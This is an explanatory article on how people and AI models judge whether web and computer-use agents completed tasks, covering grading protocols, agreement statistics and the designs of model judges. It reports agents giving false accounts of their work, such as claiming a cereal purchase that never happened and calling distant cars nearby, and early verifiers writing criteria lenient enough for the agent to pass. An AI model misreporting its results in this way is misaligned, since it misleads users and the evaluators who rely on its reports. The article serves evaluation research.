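# Human-surrogate evaluation of AI agents: how people and models judge task completion in the user's place

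## What does it mean to judge an agent's work in the user's place?

Web agents and computer-use agents are programs, built around an AI model, that operate software on a person's behalf. A web agent works inside a browser, while a computer-use agent controls the whole computer with mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a computer-use agent an instruction in ordinary language and a screenshot of the desktop. The agent responds with a line of code that clicks at a pair of coordinates, types some text or presses a key, and then receives the next screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task done, declares it impossible or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments.

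After an agent attempts a task, a judge has to decide whether it did what the instruction asked. In research and testing there is seldom a real user to ask, so a surrogate judge, which can be a person or a model, decides in the user's place. "Human-surrogate evaluation" is a descriptive label for this, not an established term. Researchers write of human evaluation, LLM-as-a-judge (an LLM is a large language model), verifiers and reward models, depending on who or what judges and how the verdict is used. An agent's published success rate is the average of these verdicts over many tasks. Developers also use the verdicts to choose which runs to train the next agent on, so a wrong verdict can teach it the wrong behaviour.

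### What a run records

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task; most papers say "trajectory". Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

where s_t is the screenshot at step t and a_t is the action that led to it. The number of steps T runs from a handful for filling in a form to hundreds for work in several stages. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of 1,302 runs with expert labels, also keep the reasoning that the agent wrote before each action. They store two textual versions of every page as well: the DOM tree, which is the page's underlying structure, and the accessibility tree, a shorter list of its elements with their roles and text.

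Such a record has gaps. No log records what the user had in mind, and a screenshot of a shop does not show the shop's order database. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that if a log lacks screenshots, tool responses or timestamps, it may be impossible to tell afterwards why a run failed.

Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was instructed to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box from the Cereals category of a mock online shop. The agent found the right product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs, and added it to the cart. It then reported that it had found the cereal and stopped without placing the order. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted the run, and its written reasoning included the false claim that the agent had purchased the cereal.

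### Why the user is absent

The cereal task comes from *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of web tasks that depend on what things look like, and no customer was waiting for the cereal. Benchmark tasks usually come from researchers rather than customers. For *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues went through their browser histories to see what people do online, then wrote 241 templates that yield 812 tasks. Xie and colleagues took 369 desktop tasks from their own experience and from sources such as forums and tutorials. Nine members of the team, all with a computer science background, prepared the starting state for each task and wrote the program that tests the result.

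Benchmarks work this way because they have to give every agent the same request, from the same starting point, many times. WebArena's websites are self-hosted copies that reset to a fixed state, and OSWorld runs in a virtual machine, which also protects real computers from an agent's mistakes. Real customers are hard to use in these repeated tests because, once they have the cereal, they no longer want an agent to buy it.

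The drawback is that whoever writes the task also decides what counts as finishing it. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) argue that a test written in advance reflects its author's idea of success, while for open-ended work, whether a result is acceptable often depends on who asked for it. Their platform collects users' votes, so they have an interest in this argument, and their paper contains no measurements to support it. Still, the argument is hard to dispute, because two people who type the same sentence can want different things.

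### Five sources of a verdict

A verdict on a run can come from the user, a human grader, a model judge, a simulated user or a checker, which differ most in the evidence available to them. A human grader is a person who judges the recorded run of a task they did not set for their own use. A model judge is an AI model, or a chain of model calls, that judges the recorded run. A simulated user is a model that plays the person making the request, answers the agent's questions and may rate the result. A checker is a program, written for one task, that tests an answer, a web address, the content of a page or the final state of the machine.

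| Source | Screenshots of the run | Hidden machine state | The user's unstated wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Often only the result, unless a replay is available | Only through its effects, such as a parcel or a charge | Yes |
| Human grader | Normally all of them | Sometimes, with access to the test environment | No, only a guess |
| Model judge | All or a selection, sometimes text instead | Rarely | No, only a guess |
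| Simulated user | Often none, only the conversation | Only what the researchers show it | Those in its written profile |
| Checker | None, or the pages its author chose | Yes, where its author chose to look | No |

A few projects ask people to judge agents' work on tasks they submitted themselves. For *BrowserArena* (2025), participants on the survey platform Prolific submitted tasks and voted for the agent that had done better. Kovuru and Jannu's design also lets the person who submitted a task judge the two competing runs, without knowing which system produced which. Such a vote only ranks the two attempts, so an agent can win without completing the task. *BrowserArena* counted only "left", "right" and "tie" votes and ignored votes that both agents were bad, in order to measure partial progress.

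Human graders usually get the fullest view of the run itself. The six experts who labelled runs for Lù and colleagues saw the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the shop or the accessibility tree when the screenshots left them unsure. A grader who looks for an order confirmation in the cereal run will not find one. Model judges vary much more in what they receive. Rosset and colleagues compare three designs. One receives the screenshots and the agent's closing message but no list of actions, another receives the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the closing message, and their own receives screenshots, actions and the closing message.

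Some researchers use a simulated user to try to supply the wishes that a grader would otherwise have to guess. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the original task and a profile of 37 attributes, and the model phrases the request in that person's words. The agent sees only the conversation. Afterwards the simulated user rates its satisfaction from 1 to 5, and on tasks that change something on a website, it rates again after seeing what changed. In one run, the task was to send an offer on a copy of a freelancing site. The simulated user, playing an older person, asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything, and the agent stopped before sending. The checker recorded a failure, but the simulated user gave 5 out of 5. The agent in the cereal run also stopped one step short of a commitment, but here the user had asked for caution. Because the researchers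 and the model invented this user, the rating shows only what a person with that profile might think.

A checker ignores what the agent claims, unless the claim is the answer under test. For a task about buying a red blanket, the VisualWebArena checker opens the page of the latest order and looks for the product's code and the word "Red". A similar checker for the cereal task would find no order for Cocoa Puffs and correctly return a failure, whatever the agent had written in its message. In OSWorld, checkers for desktop tasks read spreadsheets, configuration files and browser cookies, for instance to test whether Amazon's cookies are gone. Some checkers also rely on a model's judgment. WebArena's checkers pass some free-form answers to GPT-4, which decides whether they mean the same as the reference answer, and VisualWebArena's include yes-or-no questions about a picture, such as whether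 it shows a polo shirt.

### The reasonable user

Graders who cannot ask the user need a rule for guessing what the user would say. Lù and colleagues asked their graders whether the sequence of actions had achieved the goal. Rosset and colleagues specify whose view counts by asking "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" from the position of someone who issued the task and is now examining the end state.

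Rosset and colleagues fill in the standard with several assumptions about a reasonable user. This user cares about the primary intent, so someone who wants a table booked will accept a different booking site unless they said otherwise. A reasonable user forgives small discrepancies, such as an agent rounding $5.95 to $6, but not side effects that nobody asked for, such as a warranty bought along with the product, or claims that the agent made up. Rosset and colleagues present these as assumptions, adopted to make progress on a question that has no single answer.

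By this standard, the cereal run fails because the user wanted the cereal bought. But the same paper's rubric for a task that ends "then buy it on Amazon" requires progress only up to the point of purchase, so whether a run that stops there passes may depend on whether graders read "buy" as permission to pay.

The question about the reasonable user produces an outcome verdict, a yes or no on whether the user's goal was achieved. Rosset and colleagues keep it apart from a process score, which grades how well the agent carried out the parts of the task. They compute the process score from a rubric, a list of separate criteria that each carry a number of points:

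process score = points earned ÷ points available

The sums include only the criteria that apply. If the task is to buy organic blueberries or, failing that, ordinary ones, the criterion for ordinary blueberries doesn't apply when the shop has organic ones.

Suppose a rubric for the cereal gave 2 points for opening the right category, 4 for picking the cheapest box with a character on it and 4 for placing the order. The agent would earn 6 of 10 points, a process score of 0.6, but the outcome would still be a failure. Now suppose the agent had tried to pay, the shop's checkout page had crashed, and the agent had reported this clearly. The outcome would still be a failure, because the user would again have no cereal. But the agent would get a full process score, because Rosset and colleagues do not penalise it for obstacles outside its control. A user cares mainly about the outcome, but a developer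 deciding whether to fix the agent or the website also needs the process score.

### Measuring a judge

Researchers measure how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with a reference, usually labels from human graders. Below, "truly succeeded" means "succeeded according to the reference". Suppose 30 of 100 runs truly succeeded, and the judge accepts 24 of those 30 and 14 of the 70 failures.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
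|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 14 accepted failures are false positives, the same type of error as GPT-4o's verdict on the cereal run. The 6 rejected successes are false negatives. The usual measures are all calculated from these four inner cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the reference | (24 + 56) ÷ 100 = 80% |
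| Precision | Share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | 24 ÷ 38 = 63% |
| Recall | Share of truly successful runs that the judge accepted | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of true failures that the judge accepted | 14 ÷ 70 = 20% |
| False negative rate | Share of true successes that the judge rejected | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% |

Anyone who relied on this judge would report a success rate of 38% for an agent whose true rate is 30%.

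Accuracy on its own can flatter a judge. One that rejected every run without looking would be right 70% of the time here, simply because most runs fail. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. The observed agreement is 0.80. If the judge accepted 38% of runs at random and the reference independently accepted 30%, they would both accept a run with probability 0.38 × 0.30 and both reject it with probability 0.62 × 0.70:

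chance agreement = 0.114 + 0.434 = 0.548

kappa = (0.80 − 0.548) ÷ (1 − 0.548) = 0.252 ÷ 0.452 ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The judge that rejects everything has a kappa of 0, despite its 70% accuracy.

Which measure matters depends on how the judgments are used. Lù and colleagues put precision first, because developers who train an agent on accepted runs also train it on every false positive. Low recall makes them discard usable examples, which is usually less harmful. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only 10 of the 100 runs had truly succeeded and the judge's two error rates stayed at 20%, it would accept 8 successes and 18 failures, and its precision would fall from 63% to 31%. Precision figures from agents of very different ability are therefore not directly comparable.

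The term "false positive rate" is also ambiguous. In the table, it is the share of failed runs that were accepted, which is 14 of 70, or 20%. The share of accepted runs that had failed is 14 of 38, or 37%. Rosset and colleagues use the term in the first sense when they compare judges. But they use it in the second sense for their expert's review of 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' graders had accepted, of which the expert rejected 8, or 27%.

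### How the methods developed

Some early benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, which penalises an agent for taking a different but valid route. Others, such as MiniWoB++ and WebShop, already tested the result, though in simplified environments. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues' WebArena benchmark tested results on realistic copies of websites. Xie and colleagues extended this approach to the desktop in 2024, with 134 different evaluation functions. Results were harder to check on live websites, because their content changes and many questions have open-ended answers. *WebVoyager* (2024) therefore relied mainly on human graders, who saw every screenshot and action and gave a yes-or-no verdict. It also proposed GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, as an automatic substitute. In the same year, Pan and colleagues tested model judges on WebArena runs by comparing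 their verdicts with the benchmark's own checker, not with human labels. The best judge matched the checker 80.6% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on runs where the checker was wrong.

Later work returned to human verdicts as the reference. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compared several model judges, including a new one called WebJudge, with human verdicts on six web agents. Practice still varies. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that some developers graded their agents' WebVoyager runs entirely by hand, while others combined automatic verdicts with selective human review. It recommends human annotation until researchers have validated an automatic judge more rigorously, but detailed annotation takes a lot of time. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has people label the individual steps of a run against its subgoals, and its annotators spent more than 5,000 hours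 on 305 tasks.

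## How do people grade an agent's run, and how far do they agree?

Researchers usually test model judges and checkers against human verdicts, so their results depend on how people reached those verdicts. A human grader typically opens a replay of the run, reads the task, steps through the screenshots and actions, and answers a few fixed questions. Research teams choose different graders, show them different information and settle disputes differently, and these choices can change the result a great deal. When Rosset and colleagues showed graders a model's assessment of runs the graders had already judged, the success rate they gave the agent fell from 27% to 16%.

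### Three grading protocols

The six people who graded runs for Lù and colleagues all did research on web agents and knew the tasks and websites well. Their interface replayed each run step by step and marked on every screenshot the element that the agent had acted on. For each run, they answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Did the sequence of actions achieve the goal?
- Did the agent take unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects?
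- Did the agent loop through actions that made no progress towards the goal?

The graders judge success and side effects separately. If an agent buys several irrelevant products when the user wanted one, they flag a side effect whether or not they judge the run a success. A single expert labelled most of the runs, and the graders discussed ambiguous ones until they settled on a clear label.

*An Illusion of Progress?* introduces Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, and reports about 1,800 runs by six agents. At least two people graded each run, and a third decided when they disagreed. Graders saw the task description, the agent's actions and the screenshots, but not its reasoning or closing message. Some agents don't supply both anyway; OpenAI's Operator gives no intermediate reasoning, and an agent called SeeAct returns no final response. Without the closing message,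 graders can't be misled by a false claim in it, but they also can't tell whether the agent told the user what it found.

The same team tried to prevent some disagreements before grading began. They checked 650 tasks from an older collection, Mind2Web, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. For the new benchmark, they left out ambiguous tasks and rewrote 24 others to make them solvable or more clearly worded.

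Rosset and colleagues gave their graders more formal training. For CUAVerifierBench, a collection of labelled runs for testing model judges, they hired outside graders through Browserbase, a company that also employs one of the paper's authors. The graders first practised on 10 runs that came with reference answers. They then judged 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small agent from Microsoft, on Online-Mind2Web tasks. Two people graded each run, in two stages:

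1. In the blind stage, they saw the task, the run and a rubric with no scores filled in. They judged outcome and process separately and scored the run against the rubric.
2. In the informed stage, they saw the verdict, rubric scores and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, the model judge that Rosset and colleagues had built, and said whether they agreed.

A third person broke ties between graders. The blind stage was only partly blind, because graders didn't know the Universal Verifier's verdict but knew from the rubric it had written which parts of the task it would score.

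| | Lù and colleagues | *An Illusion of Progress?* | Rosset and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,302 | About 1,800 | 106 |
| Graders per run | One for most runs | At least two | Two |
| Evidence | Screenshots, actions and reasoning, plus the test environment if needed | Task, actions and screenshots | Task, run and unscored rubric |
| Disputes | Discussion | Third grader | Third grader |
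| Model's verdict | Not part of the protocol | Not part of the protocol | Shown in the second stage |

### How often two graders agree

To check consistency, Lù and colleagues had a second expert label the runs of one agent, built on GPT-4o, on one benchmark, WebArena. The two experts gave the same answer about success in 89.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. The experts' labels put this agent's success rate on its WebArena test tasks at 42.3%, and if both graders accepted runs at about that rate, kappa would be close to 0.78:

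chance agreement ≈ 0.423² + 0.577² ≈ 0.51

kappa ≈ (0.893 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.78

This is a high value, but it comes from colleagues who judged one agent on mock websites that they knew well. Easy cases can also raise agreement, because graders will rarely disagree about an agent that ran out of steps halfway through a task. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 runs that went over the step limit, out of 1,302 in the whole collection, and the experts had labelled 94% of those 707 as failures.

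The contracted graders agreed less often, giving the same outcome verdict on 79.6% of the 103 runs compared in the blind stage (kappa 0.57). They agreed even less about process. They were outsiders who had done 10 practice runs, and the tasks took place on live websites. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap in agreement comes from the graders and how much from the runs.

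Dong and colleagues instead collected runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures and asked graders whether that verdict was right. Graders could answer that the agent really had failed, that the checker had rejected a good result, that the task was broken, or that the evidence was insufficient. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them using a screenshot replay, without seeing the models' labels or each other's.

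Those 104 runs were deliberately harder than average, with all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure and only 30 on which they had agreed. The two human groups chose the same answer for 85.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.59. Raw agreement was higher than among the contracted graders, but kappa was almost the same because most of the runs were genuine failures, which made chance agreement more likely. Two groups answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 65% of the runs, compared with about 53% for the contracted graders.

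| Graders | Runs | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts (Lù and colleagues) | One agent on WebArena | 89.3% | About 0.78 (estimate) |
| Two contracted graders, blind stage (Rosset and colleagues) | 103 runs of one agent | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Two groups of people (Dong and colleagues) | 104 hard cases | 85.6% | 0.59 |

A kappa of 0.59 still leaves room for quite different conclusions. Dong and colleagues calculated how often each judge called the benchmark's verdict wrong, either because of the checker or because the task was broken:

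| Judge | Benchmark verdicts called wrong, out of 104 |
|---|---|
| Human group 1 | 21 (20.2%) |
| Human group 2 | 14 (13.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 (13.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet | 8 (7.7%) |

The lowest figure comes from a model, so the full range of 7.7% to 20.2% overstates how far people differ. Still, one human group found one and a half times as many errors as the other in the same runs. A researcher who hired only one group would have published a noticeably different error rate depending on which one they chose. The usual confidence interval wouldn't have shown this difference, because it reflects the number of runs and assumes the labels are correct.

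### A stricter second look

Two graders can also agree because they are lenient in the same way or overlook the same things. One check on this is the review by the expert working with Rosset and colleagues, who applied the group's guidelines to 30 accepted runs from AgentRewardBench and rejected 8 (27%). The expert drew the 30 at random from runs that the agent had ended itself within its step limit. In one rejected run, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a screenshot from a mobile device.

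If the two experts on the GPT-4o runs were equally strict, their agreement rate implies that each would have rejected about one in eight of the runs that the other accepted. The outside expert rejected a larger share, 27%, but the sample of 30 is small, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 14% to 44%.

The review also calls for caution because it relied on one person, who knew that the original graders had accepted every run. It covered only those accepted runs, so it could find wrongly accepted runs but not wrongly rejected ones. Some of the 8 rejections may also reflect a difference in guidelines, since Rosset and colleagues treat an unrequested side effect as an outcome failure in almost every case, whereas Lù and colleagues ask about side effects separately. The mobile screenshot looks more like a mistake, because the instruction asked for a desktop one and the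 picture was visible.

### What happened when graders saw a model's verdict

In the second stage of the study by Rosset and colleagues, graders changed 34 individual outcome verdicts (16.6%) after seeing the Universal Verifier's assessment. Of these, 31 went from success to failure. The other three went from failure to success, two agreeing with the verifier's verdict and one disagreeing with it.

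The published accuracy and error rates make it possible to work out what this did to the final labels for the 106 runs:

| | Blind stage | Informed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Graders and model both accept | 11 | 11 |
| Only the graders accept | 18 | 6 |
| Only the model accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Both reject | 73 | 85 |
| Success rate according to the graders | 27% | 16% |
| Kappa between graders and model | 0.39 | 0.63 |

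In the blind stage, the graders and the model disagreed on 22 runs, and in 18 of these the graders had accepted a run that the model rejected. This makes the direction of the changes less surprising, because anyone who moved towards the model, for whatever reason, would usually have moved from success to failure.

This table also explains why the paper gives the kappa for these runs as 0.39 in one place and 0.58 in another. Appendix B.2 shows that 0.39 measures agreement between the Universal Verifier and the graders' blind labels. The 0.58 in the main results table measures the verifier's agreement with the labels that graders gave after seeing its output, averaged over three runs of the verifier. The 0.63 above also uses these informed labels, but presumably compares them with the particular output that the graders saw. Agreement between the graders themselves has a kappa of 0.57 in the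 blind stage and 0.53 in the informed stage.

On blind labels alone, the verifier agrees with people clearly less than people agree with each other, with a kappa of 0.39 compared with 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the two levels of agreement are about the same because they use the verifier's kappa of 0.58, which is close to the human values of 0.53 and 0.57.

Another oddity is that raw agreement between the two graders rose from 79.6% to 82.5% in the informed stage, while their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The cause is the wave of new failure verdicts. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

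chance agreement = (raw agreement − kappa) ÷ (1 − kappa)

The agreement expected by chance is about 53% in the blind stage and 63% in the informed stage. If both graders were equally strict, each accepted about 39% of runs in the first stage and 25% in the second. When most verdicts are failures, two graders agree more often by chance, so the same rate of agreement gives a lower kappa.

The 39% is also well above the 27% success rate in the final blind labels, which shows how much a study's method of settling disputes can change the result. Since the graders agreed on 79.6% of the runs, both must have accepted about 28% of them, and at least one must have accepted about 49%. Counting a run as a success only if both graders accepted it would therefore give a success rate about 20 points lower than counting it if either did. The final labels are close to the lower figure, so nearly all of the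 disputed runs seem to have been labeled failures.

### Missed evidence or deference?

Graders may have changed their verdicts because the model pointed out evidence they had missed. Rosset and colleagues quote a grader who describes four such cases. In one, an agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters, so the grader was inclined to trust the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. In another, the agent found the names of a set of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave them to the user. Anyone can check both mistakes against the record.

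The grader's other two examples are less clear-cut. One agent had listed services at some UPS locations that sounded normal for UPS, but no screenshot showed them. Another had filtered for weekly house cleaning on one platform, then recommended a provider from a different source without confirming that it offered weekly cleaning. In both cases, the model's input led the grader to demand more proof. This may well be the better standard, but it means the grader became stricter as well as noticing missed evidence. A user might have been happy with the UPS answer if the services were in fact available.

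The other explanation is that graders deferred to the model. They had stepped through a run once, then read a detailed argument for a verdict and had to say whether they agreed. Some people go along with a confident argument, especially if checking it means going back through dozens of screenshots. Thirty-three of the 34 changes moved towards the model's verdict, but this would happen under either explanation.

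After the second stage, the final labels still accepted 6 runs that the model had rejected and rejected 4 that it had accepted, so the graders did not simply defer to the model. Together with the Porsche and map cases, this suggests that missed evidence explains a good part of the change. The study had no comparison group, so the size of that part is unknown. Researchers could show some graders a deliberately wrong verdict with an equally detailed argument, and give others a second look at the run with no verdict. If many graders accepted the wrong verdict, deference would be a serious problem. If the second look alone produced most of the changes, the model's reasoning would matter less than the extra time.

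Until someone does this, the informed labels are probably the better guide to whether Fara-7B completed its tasks, since they are based on more of the evidence. But they are a poor reference for measuring the Universal Verifier, because it helped produce them.

### Why graders disagree

Some instructions have more than one reasonable reading. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user asking where the AI conference NeurIPS 2025 is taking place. The conference had a secondary venue in Mexico City, and graders who have seen the same screenshots can still disagree about whether an answer that leaves it out is good enough. Giving graders more training won't help much unless the guidelines cover the case. Removing ambiguous tasks helps, as in *An Illusion of Progress?*, but real users will still make ambiguous requests.

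Long runs cause a different problem, because the decisive evidence may appear on a single screen. Runs by OpenAI's Operator often contained more than 100 screenshots. Even in shorter runs, the detail that matters can be tiny. One agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performed, and it opened the abstract of the right paper. The abstract gave an improvement of 2.8% on a standard measure, but the agent reported 6.2%. Rosset and colleagues present this as an error that people are likely to miss. A grader who sees the right page and a plausible number has little reason to check one against the other.

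Graders also fill gaps with what they already know, as the UPS example shows. A methodical run encourages this, because a grader who has seen ten correct steps tends to assume the last one was correct too. In the quoted grader's experience, the misses often came at the end, when the agent chose the wrong item or didn't deliver what it had found.

Strictness varies between research teams as well as between individuals. Rosset and colleagues tell graders to forgive trivial discrepancies. Online-Mind2Web's instructions for its model judge are much stricter. If a task asks for prices from $25 to $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0 to $200, the run fails. A grader following Rosset and colleagues' guidelines might accept that run if the agent went on to choose a suitable product.

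The evidence a protocol gives graders can lead them to fail a run they would otherwise accept, just as a stricter rule can. The Brooklyn maps run failed because the agent's final answer didn't contain the list. A grader who saw only the actions and screenshots would see the agent reach the right page and might well accept the run. A disagreement between two datasets may therefore be weak evidence of how careful their graders were.

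### What extra graders add, and what they cost

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had three coding agents attempt 55 programming tasks with a total of 365 requirements. Three experts, each with more than five years of experience in AI research and development, judged whether each agent had met each requirement. They agreed on basic standards beforehand but got few instructions, because the researchers wanted to capture the biases of ordinary human grading. Any two experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, depending on the pair and the agent.

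The experts then presented evidence to each other and argued until they reached consensus on every requirement. Zhuge and colleagues used the consensus to estimate how often each expert had been wrong at first. For a system called GPT-Pilot, the three error rates were 9.0%, 12.6% and 23.8%. A majority vote of the three was wrong 6.0% of the time.

This is almost exactly what independent mistakes would produce. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two people are wrong about the same requirement. With error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃, the probability of that is

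e₁e₂(1 − e₃) + e₁e₃(1 − e₂) + e₂e₃(1 − e₁) + e₁e₂e₃

which comes to 5.7% here. The close match suggests that most of the errors were individual lapses, such as overlooking an error message, and a second or third grader is a good remedy for those.

Adding graders does much less to correct a mistake that they all make. The three experts whose errors were counted also produced the consensus, so if all three misread a requirement in the same way, the calculation would count no error. To guard against this, Zhuge and colleagues asked ten more experts to judge seven sample tasks, and the new group's majority vote matched the original consensus 95% of the time. That is reassuring for those tasks, although experts from the same field may share some habits. The 8 rejected runs from AgentRewardBench show why it helps to include someone from outside the original team.

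Zhuge and colleagues suggest either a round of debate after the first verdicts or a majority vote among a larger panel, and cite recommendations for more than five people. They prefer debate because experts are expensive. In their own study, the three graders spent an estimated 58 hours in total on the first round and another 28.5 on the debate. Across 165 runs, each grader averaged about 7 minutes to judge a run, and the three together spent about 31 minutes per run including the debate. At an assumed $15 an hour, the total was $1,297.50, or just under $8 per run. Experts with the graders' qualifications would normally cost much more.

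At 7 minutes per verdict, two graders would need about 420 hours between them to judge the 1,800 runs in *An Illusion of Progress?*, not counting the time a third person would spend on disputes. This estimate is rough because coding projects and web runs take different amounts of time to judge. Still, a team that tests a new version of its agent every week could not repeat that much grading each time.

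## How does a model judge an agent's run?

A team that cannot pay people to grade every new version of its agent can have a model judge the recorded runs. The main difficulty is choosing what to show the judge. If a run has more than 100 screenshots, a judge given all of them has to find one detail in a very long input, which may exceed what the model can process at once, while a judge given only a few may never see that detail.

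The agent's own account is much shorter, but it may be false. An agent called Browser Use had to show Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, on the used-car site CarMax. Its closing message, which *An Illusion of Progress?* reproduces, presented cars in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Murrieta, California, as near Kentwood. A judge that accepted the first line of that message as true would mark the run as successful.

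### Final answers, last pages and summaries

The judge in *WebVoyager* is a single call to GPT-4V, which receives the task, the agent's final answer and the last k screenshots, and returns a yes or no. It gets no list of the agent's actions. Later users have chosen different values of k. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses the last 15 screenshots, while Rosset and colleagues use the whole run, or the last 30 screenshots if it is longer. Both use GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V, which OpenAI has deprecated. Two success rates attributed to the WebVoyager judge can therefore come from different models given different numbers of screenshots.

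In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their judge the instruction, the full list of actions and only the last screenshot. In preliminary tests, adding earlier screenshots had not improved its verdicts, probably because models at the time handled long inputs poorly. In one version, GPT-4V viewed the screenshot directly, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. In the other, a smaller model described the screenshot, and a text-only model gave a verdict based on the description, the actions and the instruction.

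The describing model isn't given the instruction, because when it was, it was more likely to report things that would have mattered for the task but weren't on the page. To get detailed enough descriptions, Pan and colleagues trained an open model on 1,263 screenshots, using descriptions that GPT-4V had drafted and the team had corrected. This version can run cheaply on a team's own machines, and anyone can read the description to see what the verdict was based on. However, the deciding model can't use anything the description leaves out. With GPT-4 as the deciding model, this version matched WebArena's checker 82.1% of the time. GPT-4V matched it 80.6% of the time when looking at the screenshot directly, and Lù and colleagues give this lower figure as the best result from this work.

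*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a judge to produce training data. The system explores a website, works out afterwards what instruction each sequence of actions could have fulfilled, and keeps the useful pairs as demonstrations. As Lù and colleagues describe the judge, one model compares the accessibility trees of successive pages and writes down what changed. Another model reads these summaries, reasons about them and rates the run from 1 to 5, and a cut-off at 4 turns the rating into a yes or no. The summaries cover the whole run at modest length, but the judge gets no images of the pages, so it would struggle with the cereal task, where the agent had to recognise a cartoon character on a box.

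Lù and colleagues removed the helper models altogether. Their judge makes one call to one model, which reads:

- the goal
- the web address, action and agent's reasoning at each step
- the last page, as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree.

The model writes out its reasoning, then answers the graders' three questions about success, side effects and loops, plus a fourth about how efficiently the agent worked. More input did not always help. A judge built on GPT-4o mini had lower precision on success when given both forms of the last page than when given the screenshot alone.

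A single-call judge is cheap to run and works with text-only models. Its weakness is that it receives the agent's thoughts from every step but only the final state of the environment, so it has little to check those thoughts against.

### Choosing screenshots from the whole run

WebJudge, the judge in *An Illusion of Progress?*, draws on the whole run but filters it first. It works in three steps:

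1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search. The team instructs it not to add anything that the task doesn't state.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates from 1 to 5 how relevant it is to completing the task. Screenshots rated 3 or higher go forward.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots with its notes on them, and the full list of actions. It then returns "success" or "failure".

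The team left the agent's final answer out of these inputs because agents often make false claims there, as in the CarMax run. Like the human graders in the same study, WebJudge therefore has no record of what the agent told the user. In the image-captioning run, its inputs would include the right abstract but not the wrong figure that the agent reported. However, when the team tested WebJudge on the runs that Lù and colleagues had collected, they attached the agent's reasoning to each action, so the judge did receive part of the agent's own account.

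WebJudge also has rules about how the agent does a task. If a task asks for the cheapest or newest item, the agent has to use the website's sort function, unless the page already shows every available item. Typing all the requirements into a search box counts as a failure, because the results might not meet them. These rules give the judge something visible to check, but they could fail an agent that found the cheapest item by reading through several pages of unsorted results, even though the user would have the right product.

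The number of model calls grows with the length of the run. For 47 screenshots, WebJudge needs 49 calls: one for the key points, one for each screenshot and one for the verdict. A small model, WebJudge-7B, was trained to describe and rate the screenshots so that a large model is called only twice, for the key points and the verdict, however long the run is.

### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues split the judgement into many more parts. They define a judge as a function V that takes a goal g and a run τ. The simplest kind returns 0 or 1. Their Universal Verifier returns

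V(g, τ) = (r_proc, r_out, d)

where r_proc is the process score, between 0 and 1, r_out is the outcome verdict, either 0 or 1, and d is a report on what went wrong and at which step. It works as follows:

1. Write a rubric from the task alone, and check whether any of its criteria depend on each other.
2. Score the rubric using only the agent's actions and text.
3. Rate every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
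4. Select the k most relevant screenshots for each criterion and write down what they show.
5. Decide which conditional criteria apply.
6. Compare the rubric's assumptions with what the screenshots show.
7. Score the rubric again, this time with the screenshots.
8. Look for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
9. Decide whether the user's goal was achieved.
10. Classify and locate each failure, using a list of 24 error types.

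The verifier writes the rubric before it sees the run so that the run can't influence the criteria. In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run. The model tended to write criteria lenient enough for the agent to meet, or criteria that described what the agent had done instead of what the user had asked for.

### How a rubric goes wrong

An error in the rubric affects everything that follows. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's gain in agreement with human labels during development.

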